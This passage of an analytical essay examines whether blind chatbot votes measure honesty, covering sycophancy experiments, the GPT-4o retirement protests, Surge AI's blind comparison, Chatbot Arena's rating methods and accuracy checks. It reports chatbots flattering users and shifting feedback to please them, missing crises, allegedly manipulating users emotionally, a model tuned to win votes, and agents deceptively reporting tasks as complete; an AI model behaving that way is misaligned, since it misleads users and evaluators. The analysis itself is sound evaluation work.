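In the experiments by Cheng and by Naveed, people trusted agreeable chatbots more even though no brand seems to have been shown. Hiding a chatbot's name would therefore not be enough to make users' votes measure honesty. The same applies to pairwise arenas, where more votes would only measure people's preferences more precisely. Hiding the name can also do harm, because someone who had read about the April update would not know which praise came from GPT-4o, and so when to be sceptical.

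The result of a blind vote also depends on the questions people ask. The four versions in Naveed and Fain's study were almost equally accurate, at 53 to 54 percent, on a large set of general-knowledge questions with no user opinion attached. Blind voters could hardly tell the objective version from the hard one on such questions. The versions do behave differently when people ask about their own plans and opinions, but voters may then prefer the less honest one.

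A better test keeps the work the same and changes what the user says about it. Naveed and Fain ran such a test on arguments, mathematical work and poems. They used GPT-4o to compare the feedback each version gave with and without a comment from the user. The table shows how often the comment made the feedback more positive, excluding ties. A version that ignored the comments would score about 50 percent.

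| User's comment | Objective | Default | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| "I wrote" it | 64.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| "I did not write" it | 48.0% | 45.6% | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| "I really dislike" it | 7.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Even the objective version gave more positive feedback when users said they liked the work or had written it. The default version, which people had trusted most in conversation, was also the one whose feedback changed most when users said they liked the work.

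## Protests and blind tests when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, a little over three months after withdrawing the flattering April update, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It suddenly removed GPT-4o for most users, including people who had grown attached to it. Thousands protested, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and soon afterwards OpenAI restored it to the menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

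On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, explaining that its newer models had become warmer and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers can use some versions through the API until January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

Protesters disputed the 0.1 percent figure because free users couldn't select GPT-4o and ChatGPT kept moving paying users to GPT-5, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology news article. The objection is fair, since if one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. That is still a small minority, but a determined one, and a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October 2026.

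The protesters were loyal to one model version, GPT-4o, and that loyalty turned them against OpenAI. GPT-5 also came from OpenAI and appeared in ChatGPT, so fondness for the company or the product should have helped it. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that people's attachment to specific models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

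### What the protesters wrote

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 27 percent described some kind of relationship with GPT-4o, for example as a companion. Thirteen percent met Lai's measure of "instrumental dependency", which was meant to capture people who had built the model into their work.

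Few of those posts can have been about work, though. At most 56 of the 192 instrumental posts fall under Lai's categories for productivity and decision-making. The rest must come from a category called personal relevance, which is about feeling respected, validated and understood.

Some users made claims about quality. One wrote that the older models "were so much more creative than GPT-5". Another didn't care whether the new model was smarter, because "A lot of smart people are assholes." Claims about care were more dramatic. One person wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression". "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," said another, who had given their chatbot that name.

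These posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28 percent of them. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to classify them. It labelled 22,879 posts as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each post could count towards two reasons.

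| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its manner of conversation or the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights, such as choice and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equal replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

Neither Lai nor Wu has a category for honesty. The closest is trust, which Wu combines with emotional support, so the figures don't distinguish people who thought GPT-4o told them the truth from people who felt safe talking to it. Wu also combines style with quality. The percentages are rough. When one person reclassified 200 posts, their agreement with the majority verdict of five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the reasons in the table, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by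 chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Users who trusted the model often distrusted the company. The most common theme in the posts Wu studied was how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether users could still trust it. Among posts that made a demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, slightly more than the 42 percent that wanted access to GPT-4o.

Some of the anger over GPT-4o's replacement was about losing the choice of model. Lai found that 16 of the 31 posts with words like "forced" also used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that hardly mentioned the loss of choice. The first group is small, and people who write about being forced are naturally likely to mention their rights. Still, someone who resents having a new model imposed on her may describe it more harshly than if she had chosen it.

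The tone of the protest also varied by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first two days and found emotional attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English. Naito and GPT-5 classified the posts separately, and Naito settled their disagreements. Ambiguous posts went into the more emotional category, which probably raised both figures. Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about how well the models performed.

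All three researchers searched for posts about losing GPT-4o, so their samples can't show how common attachment to the model was among ChatGPT users. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small study of several platforms, notes that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable.

### A broken switch and a hidden one

Some of the early complaints about GPT-5's quality were due to a temporary fault. GPT-5 was a set of models, and an automatic switch chose which one answered each question. The switch broke for several hours on the first day. In an update reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, so users who noticed a drop in quality that day may have been right. Naito collected posts over the next two days, when many people would still have had that first impression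 in mind.

High expectations may have made the reaction to GPT-5 worse. Altman had promised OpenAI's "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet", according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*. In Morabito's experiment with misleading landing pages, the more a page oversold a model, the further opinions of that model fell. The name GPT-5 could have hurt the new model in the same way.

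In September 2025, ChatGPT could switch users who had selected GPT-4o to another model when a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional subject. This was close to an accidental label swap. Users complained that another model was answering in GPT-4o's place, and on September 27 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that such switches happened.

Users objected to the answers even though the name they had chosen was still GPT-4o, which is good evidence that they were attached to more than the name. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had counted the users who didn't notice a switch or who complained of one that never happened. OpenAI had also announced the system at the start of the month, so some people were probably watching for it.

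### A blind test with short answers

In August 2025 an anonymous developer put up a website where anyone could compare the two models without seeing their names. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two answers in each, and then learned which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of people who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5, though many preferred GPT-4o.

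Results that people choose to post are a poor sample. Suppose 1,000 visitors split evenly between the models. If 12 percent of those who favoured GPT-5 post their result, and 10 percent of those who favoured GPT-4o do, readers will see 60 posts for GPT-5 and 50 for GPT-4o, a majority of about 55 percent for GPT-5. The difference could come from GPT-5's supporters enjoying proving a point, or from GPT-4o's supporters being embarrassed that they had voted for its replacement.

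Each person's result is also noisy. Someone who can't tell the models apart and picks at random for 20 rounds will favour one of them by at least 12 to 8 about half the time.

To hide the models' identities, the developer told both to write short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". This was a sensible precaution, since GPT-4o was chattier and used more emoji.

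But length and chattiness were part of what people missed. VentureBeat quotes a Reddit user whose favourite had been GPT-4.5, which OpenAI removed the same day. The user was used to "a little paragraph with an exclamation point" and now got "literally one sentence". A test that requires both models to be brief can't detect that loss. A single answer to a prompt from a website is also unlike a long conversation with a chatbot that remembers last week's.

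So the website tested only which model people prefer when both write briefly and plainly. A devoted GPT-4o user who voted for GPT-5 there learned something about her taste in short answers, but she wasn't necessarily wrong about the product she used every day.

### Surge AI's 850 conversations

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 without restricting their style. It paid 490 people, who spent 750 hours on 850 conversations. Each rater wrote a prompt on a subject where personality matters, such as a request for life advice or a complaint they wanted to vent. Both models replied, under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", which Surge shuffled for every conversation. The raters then chose the reply they preferred and marked each one for problems such as length, tone and sycophancy.

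Raters preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43 percent, with ties in the other 9 percent. Surge first says that raters "slightly preferred" GPT-4o. In its conclusion, it calls the same result a "clear preference" and says the findings support users' feeling that something had been lost.

A quick calculation shows which phrase is closer. Of 850 conversations, 48 percent is 408 and 43 percent is about 366, which makes 774 votes for one model or the other. If raters had no preference on average, each model would get about 387. Chance would move that figure up or down by a standard deviation of half the square root of 774, or 13.9 votes. GPT-4o's 408 votes are 21 more than 387, so

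z = 21 / 13.9 ≈ 1.5

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 13 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.13). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5 percent. Surge rounded its percentages, but even the most favourable rounding gives a z of 1.8, which still falls short of that threshold. With the same split, Surge would have needed about 1,400 conversations to reach significance.

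The calculation also makes the result look stronger than it is, because it treats every vote as independent. Raters averaged 1.7 conversations each, and someone who likes a warm manner will tend to choose the warmer model each time. A second vote from the same rater therefore adds less information than a vote from a new rater. The evidence supports "slightly preferred" at most, and even that preference could be due to chance.

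With ties excluded, the data are compatible with GPT-4o winning anywhere from 49 to 56 percent of votes, so they don't show that people liked the models equally. They do make a large general preference unlikely, which is informative because the prompts were about the kind of personal matters on which GPT-4o's supporters said it was special.

The supporters could still be right about their own preferences. If one person in ten picked GPT-4o 90 percent of the time and everyone else chose at random, its share would be 54 percent, well within that range. The people who mourned GPT-4o online may have come largely from such a minority, and Surge didn't recruit raters for their attachment to it.

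In the two blind tests, GPT-5 was slightly ahead when both models had to write plainly, and GPT-4o was slightly ahead when they could write as usual. I think GPT-4o's appeal probably lay in its style, but the tests also used different people and different kinds of prompts, and either lead could be due to chance.

### Sycophancy in the same conversations

Surge's raters found problems with sycophancy in 9 percent of GPT-4o's responses (roughly 77) and 2 percent of GPT-5's (roughly 17), a gap much too large to be chance. Yet the models were about level in the blind vote, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. Anyone who had used the vote as an informal safety assessment would have missed the clearest difference between them.

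In one conversation, a rater asked about their lack of success in dating. GPT-4o reassured them that "you're worthy of love, just as you are", while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. The rater preferred GPT-5 and complained that GPT-4o had offered validation but nothing constructive. Another rater valued this warmth and felt that GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability behind the question, while GPT-5 had supplied only logic.

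Like Surge, OpenAI found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5 scored 0.052, according to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch. OpenAI had a reason to report success because it had set out to reduce flattery in GPT-5, but Surge paid for its own study and did not work with any AI company on it.

The 9 percent isn't a reliable rate for ordinary use. Surge connected to the models through the API, and Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved worse there than on the ChatGPT website. But raters could only mark flattery they noticed, which could make the figure too low. Surge also had raters mark problems with truthfulness but didn't discuss the results in its write-up.

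Raters often found GPT-4o less robotic than GPT-5 and sometimes more emotionally intelligent, though they found more than half of both models' responses robotic. GPT-5 was better at asking follow-up questions, which made some people feel that it was listening.

### An attempt to measure empathy

Supporters of GPT-4o often said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 responses. An automated judge, a commercial product of Michael Keeman's company, scored each response from 1 to 10 in light of the conversation so far.

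| Score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |

Empathy hardly differed between the models. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising that someone might be in danger, while GPT-4o was more careful not to give harmful advice or stray into matters for a doctor. Of the seven scores Keeman and Keeman compared, reliability, which covers factual accuracy and suitable referrals, is the closest to a measure of honesty. GPT-4o did slightly better on it, but with seven comparisons there's roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would show a difference this large by luck.

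Some alarming moments don't show up in the averages. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, a lonely retired person gradually becomes dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10. Each figure is based on only five runs.

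Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misidentified what had changed. They may well be right about crisis detection, but their case against the users' complaint about empathy is weaker than the paper's title implies.

The blind tests used the wrong successor to GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a system card describing the models and their risks, lists gpt-5-main as the replacement. The difference could matter, since Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Insights GPT-5* reports that even two full-size models with GPT-5 in their names scored quite differently when users voted on their answers.

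Keeman and Keeman say they tested default behaviour, but they told every model to "Be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations." Users had complained that GPT-5 was cold when nobody had told it to be warm. Like the website's limit on answer length, the instruction may have removed the difference those users were talking about.

The judge's scoring may also have been too lenient. All three models had a median empathy score of 9, which leaves little room for one to stand out, and no human rated the conversations. Surge's blind human raters sometimes found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent. A judge that checks whether a response acknowledges the user's feelings could give both models full marks even when a person would notice a difference in tone.

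Keeman and Keeman think GPT-4o felt more empathetic because it was less consistent, and people remembered its best moments and forgot the mediocre ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and nobody campaigned for o4-mini on that scale. They answer that o4-mini was mainly for developers, which is plausible but untested. Their measure of consistency also mixes variation between runs of the same script with variation between scripts, so a model that handles grief well and anger badly would look inconsistent even if it responded to each script the same way every time.

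### How much of the loss was real

The users were right that GPT-5 had a different manner. OpenAI had deliberately made it less effusive, and within weeks announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people found it too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's forum, quotes the announcement, which gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of the new warmth and said that sycophancy had not risen in OpenAI's internal tests. The post also complains that "Great question!" was appearing where it hadn't before.

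Whether GPT-5's manner was worse depends on which style a person prefers. The near-even split in Surge's test suggests that people who said everyone had lost something were generalising from their own taste.

Attachment probably also made the loss seem greater than it was. People were grieving and angry about having no choice, and many had first tried GPT-5 on the day it performed worst. But neither blind test measured this exaggeration, because neither compared attached users' judgments with and without the models' names visible. Swapping the names on full-length answers and having GPT-4o's supporters rate them could show how much the name affected their judgments.

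I'd trust the claims about care and safety least. In July 2026 a coalition of supporters asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for anyone to run, arguing that the company's August 2024 system card had rated the model as low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy. That document predates the version they want, and those ratings don't measure whether a model flatters lonely people or fails to notice that someone is suicidal.

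There's no reason to doubt a user who says GPT-4o comforted her during a bad night, but she can't know how it responded to other people, or whether it would have recognised a real emergency in her own case. Several families have sued OpenAI since August 2025, and seven lawsuits filed that November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users emotionally over long conversations, as 量子位 reports. These are allegations from the worst cases, just as the testimonials come from the best ones, so neither can show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed users.

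## Hidden names in Chatbot Arena's pairwise votes

The blind tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 were small and ran only once. Chatbot Arena, the best-known pairwise arena, is a free public website that has run blind comparisons continuously since 2023. Its rankings are among the most cited measures of how good AI models are.

The site began as a research project by PhD students at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena on January 28, 2026, and had more than 5 million monthly users at the time. It is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of the firms it ranks may also be its customers.

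### How a vote works

A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their responses side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of the site's early votes, describes four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site reveals the names after the vote and draws two new models for the next response. Votes that people cast after seeing the names don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

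Some models appear under code names even after the vote. Companies can test unreleased models on the site, and Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says they may test several versions of the same model.

Hiding a model's name does not keep a vote blind if the response begins by mentioning that OpenAI made the model. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who run the site, therefore removed every conversation that named a model or its maker, as they describe in *Chatbot Arena*. In July 2025 the site strengthened this filter. A language model now looks for prompts that try to make a model identify itself, such as "What is your name?", and Arena discards those votes, which make up less than 4 percent of the total, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed.

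These filters rely on voters being honest. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, however, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) estimated that people trying to promote a model could raise it several places in the rankings by casting a tenth of the votes.

### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would favour a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model one number for its strength, written ξ, and the difference between two strengths determines how often one model should beat the other:

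P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

A computer looks for the set of strengths that best fits all the recorded votes. Arena then converts them to a scale like the one that chess players use. On that scale, where R is a model's rating, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 400 points about 91 percent. A vote share of p corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

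Ratings also predict results between models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76 percent of the time.

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) launched the site with Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts both players' ratings after every game. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, better than it suits a model that stays the same. The site switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, and LMSYS, the group that then ran it, reported in a post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that the new ratings were much more stable.

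Neither method accounts for why a model wins. If some people vote for Claude because they like Anthropic, Claude's rating rises as it would if its responses had improved.

The ranking also has a fault that hidden names can't fix. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The best of 27 scores will usually be too high through luck alone, although Arena replied that this bias fades quickly as new votes come in.

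### Recognising a model by its writing

Arena's filters can't catch identity leakage when a voter simply notices a familiar manner and says nothing.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how distinctive that manner is. They collected responses to the same prompts from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek that were current in 2024. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 responses from each. On new responses, it identified the right chatbot 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

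Plain formatting does little to hide a model's identity from such a program. With four smaller open models, the classifier's accuracy was 96.3 percent on ordinary responses, 93.0 percent when the models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4 percent when they had to write without lists, bold text or other formatting. The developer of the GPT-5 blind test imposed much the same restrictions to keep people from recognising the models.

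Word choice reveals a lot about which model wrote a response. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each response into random order, the classifier did almost as well as before. But the models differ in more than word choice, since accuracy stayed above 90 percent after another model had reworded or translated the responses. For instance, ChatGPT tended to explain things in depth, while Claude was more concise and direct. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites other research that also traced paraphrased or translated text to the model that wrote it.

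Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Given four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the classifier was right 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So someone loyal to a company may recognize its models more easily than someone loyal to one version can recognize that version. Supporters of GPT-4o, for example, would have to tell it from other OpenAI models.

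None of this shows that people can do what the classifier did. Sun and colleagues didn't test human readers, and there seems to be little direct evidence on how often Arena's voters recognise a model.

There are reasons to think that some voters recognize a chatbot even when its name is hidden. The café owner has read her chatbot's answers every day for two years, and she only has to notice that one of the two responses sounds like hers, not identify all five chatbots. Voters can also learn to recognize chatbots because the site reveals the names after each vote. Somebody who has voted 200 times has seen 400 correctly labelled responses, although few people vote that often. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

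On the other hand, Arena has far more than five models, and many responses are short. The café owner's chatbot may also sound different there, without its memory of her earlier conversations.

### How loyal voters affect a blind ranking

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, and 20 percent of voters are loyal to A. These loyal voters choose A whenever they recognise it and otherwise vote fairly. Everyone else always votes fairly, so half of them choose A.

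If the site showed the names, A would get all the loyal votes and half of the rest:

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60

Now suppose the names are hidden and the loyal voters recognise A half the time. They vote for it on those occasions, and half the time on the others, so 75 percent of their votes go to A:

0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.55

| How often loyal voters recognise A | A's share of votes | A's lead in rating points |
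|---|---|---|
| Always (names shown) | 60% | 70 |
| Half the time | 55% | 35 |
| One time in ten | 51% | 7 |
| Never | 50% | 0 |

Hiding the names removes half of A's undeserved lead if loyal voters recognise A half the time, and nine tenths if they recognise A one time in ten. How well a blind arena works therefore depends largely on this recognition rate, which nobody seems to have measured.

After 10,000 votes between A and B, the margin of error on the 35-point lead would be only about 7 points, even though the entire lead came from loyalty.

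Rival loyalties can cancel out. If another 20 percent of voters are just as loyal to B and recognise it just as often, each model gets half the votes. If only 5 percent are loyal to B, A keeps a lead of about 26 rating points. This may be one reason to worry less about comparisons between two famous products than about those between a famous product and an obscure one.

Even when two models have equal numbers of fans, the vote is skewed if one model is easier to recognise. Suppose 20 percent of voters are loyal to each model, but A's fans recognise A 80 percent of the time and B's fans recognise B only 30 percent of the time. A again wins 55 percent of votes, so a distinctive style can give a product with devoted users a 35-point lead in the ratings. A loyal voter may also mistake one model for another, so a newcomer that copies A's style could pick up some of A's votes.

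### Blind votes in the middle of a named chat

Arena has found one bias that might involve this kind of recognition. Besides voting, visitors can chat directly with a model they choose by name. In early 2026 Arena began interrupting some of these chats with a blind vote, in which the user picks one of two anonymous responses and then returns to the original chat (Arena, 2026). From March, 10 percent of direct chat sessions included such comparisons between two randomly drawn models.

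In these votes, users were more likely to pick an anonymous response if it came from the same company as the model they had been talking to. For example, someone chatting with Claude would be more likely to pick a response from another Anthropic model.

Loyalty combined with identity leakage could produce this pattern, but there are at least two other explanations. People who choose Claude may like the way Anthropic's models write. The earlier part of the chat could also matter, because if Claude has written the first five answers in a certain tone and layout, a sixth from another Anthropic model will fit in, while one from another company's model may seem jarring. Arena does not report the size of the advantage or its cause.

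Arena could learn more by looking at the same users' votes in fresh conversations. If people who usually chat with Claude favoured Anthropic's models there too, the earlier answers couldn't explain the preference. Style preference or loyalty still could, and to separate those Arena would need to ask voters which model they thought had written each response.

Before including these votes in the ranking in May 2026, Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for models from the same company as the one the user was already talking to. If coming from the same company is worth 20 points on average, for example, the calculation attributes those points to the shared company instead of the model. This correction works whatever causes the advantage, but Arena has to know which company's model the user was talking to beforehand. In an ordinary battle with a new visitor, it has no such information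 about the user's loyalties.

### Named votes that Arena doesn't count

Comparing blind votes with named ones would test more directly what hiding the names achieves. According to its launch post, Arena logged all interactions from the start but analysed only the votes people cast before seeing the names. It now also has a Side by Side mode, where visitors choose two models by name and vote between them. Arena keeps these votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking.

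No one seems to have published a comparison of the platform's named and anonymous votes. It would be informative but hard to interpret, because the site chooses the models in a blind battle, while visitors choose them in Side by Side. Someone who asks to compare Claude with Gemini probably already has an opinion about one of them. The two groups of voters may also ask different questions.

A fairer experiment would show the names in a random tenth of ordinary battles, but the difference between named and blind votes would still be smaller than the full effect of loyalty. In the invented example, A leads by 70 points with names and by 35 without them. The experiment would find that showing the names adds 35 points, and a careless reader might conclude that loyalty played no part in the 35-point blind lead.

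### Length, formatting and tone

Even if no voter ever recognised a model, hidden names would leave style preference in place. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate it from the quality of the content. Their method, style control, adds features of the responses to the Bradley–Terry formula. The features are length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, they calculate a relative difference:

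Z = (length of A's response − length of B's response) / (sum of both lengths)

They measure length in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An extra 20 tokens makes a big difference between responses of 20 and 40 tokens (Z = 0.33) but almost none between 500 and 520 (Z = 0.02). With length included, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γZ))

where γ stands for how much voters reward extra length. The calculation can estimate γ because a model doesn't write the longer response every time. If longer responses tend to win whichever model wrote them, the formula gives the credit to length and not to the model.

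Suppose A usually writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, so Z is 0.5, and γ is worth 100 rating points. A's length then gives it a 50-point lead, or 57 percent of the votes, even if its content is no better, and style control removes those 50 points.

Length affected Arena's real votes much more than any kind of formatting did. After Li and colleagues controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models with surprisingly high ranks, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts. This evidence supports people who had insisted that Claude was better than its rank, even though they might have looked like loyal fans.

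Style control can also take away points that a model deserves. Working through a problem step by step makes a response longer, but may also make it better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate the effects of length and quality, and hope to run experiments that vary length at random. The effects of style may also depend on the task. When Arena found that they differed for models that search the web, it went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings as the default for that ranking.

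Later, Arena added emoji and tone to the list. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted responses into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, equivalent to a 100-point lead in the ratings. This raw figure may exaggerate the effect of tone, since better models might also have been more cheerful. But a positive tone still helped after Arena adjusted for the models' strength. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

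(Voters don't always want kindness. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, and Arena thinks this is because some people ask a chatbot to make fun of them.)

That version of Llama 4 shows what can happen when a company aims for votes. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the platform complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The platform also added Meta's public release as a separate entry. Voters may have sincerely preferred the customised model, but their preference was little guide to the model they could actually use.

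Style control doesn't remove the effect of loyalty. If A's fans recognise it by phrases it often uses and vote for it, the extra votes count as part of A's strength, because the formula has no term for those phrases. If they recognise it by its long answers, the control for length may remove part of the effect, although it wasn't designed to.

### Who votes, and how their standards change

Arena's voters are self-selected, and hiding the models' names does not change who takes part. In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, 77 percent of the conversations were in English, and the number of votes jumped when the site added new models or updated the ranking. People who vote on launch day are likely to follow AI news closely, and some may be fans of the company releasing the model.

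Chiang and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters agreed well with experts, but agreement depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, yet their agreement about which answers had better reasoning, organisation or style peaked at 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When votes on such questions are nearly arbitrary, even slight loyalty to a product could decide more of them.

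Voters' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes between models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. But when voters did pick a winner, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend in 2024.

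The same voters became harsher, so the change didn't come only from different people joining. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. Chen and colleagues followed voters by their internet address, so an office or a family could count as one person. Most likely, people had got used to better AI models elsewhere.

This finding helps in judging complaints that a familiar chatbot has got worse. People became less satisfied even though the models hadn't changed and the voters didn't know which ones they were judging. A user who says that her chatbot used to be better could therefore be wrong even if she is sincere and has no loyalty to an older version. A pairwise vote is less open to this problem than a score out of ten, because the voter judges both responses by the same raised standard.

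### Liking an answer and checking it

The most serious limit of a blind vote for judging honesty is that people vote for the response they like, and they don't have to check the facts first. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

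In 2026 Arena measured how closely its votes track accuracy. It took a random sample of battles and extracted the factual claims that a web search could confirm or refute. AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true. The results cover more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles.

Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate. Arena calls preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal", meaning that neither predicts the other well. Most of the models with the highest vote ratings lost points when accuracy counted for more. Claude and Gemini models generally stayed level or fell, while GPT and Grok models stayed level or rose. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell a long way.

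About 87 percent of the claims in ordinary text battles were true, and responses contained five claims on average. If errors were spread evenly, a response with five claims would have about an even chance of containing at least one error. Voters must often have chosen responses with mistakes, and they could hardly have looked up every claim before voting.

Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights accuracy at 25 percent and votes at 75 percent. Arena considers this more direct than style control, which adjusts for features that might distract voters from errors but doesn't check for the errors.

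The accuracy scores depend on AI search agents, which can be wrong. The scores also favour caution, because a response that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. Votes partly offset this, since people rarely vote for a chatbot that refuses to answer.

More importantly, the checks leave out opinions and omissions. If the café owner's chatbot calls her plan careful and realistic, no web search can show that to be false, and its failure to mention the missing rent isn't a claim that can be checked. She might still vote for that response in a blind battle because it is friendly, as the experiments on flattery would predict.

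Tests with a definite task can catch some of what both methods miss. In a test called BullshitBench, Arena asked more than 80 models questions based on nonsense, to see whether they would object or answer as if the questions made sense. The worst model clearly objected 2 percent of the time and the best 91 percent. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how often they take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or deceptively present a task as complete during real work sessions.

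## Automated judges that see the model's name

Arena used AI search agents for its fact-checking, but many evaluators also replace the voters with a language model, called an automated judge. They give it the answers to compare and instructions on what to look for, and it scores or ranks them.

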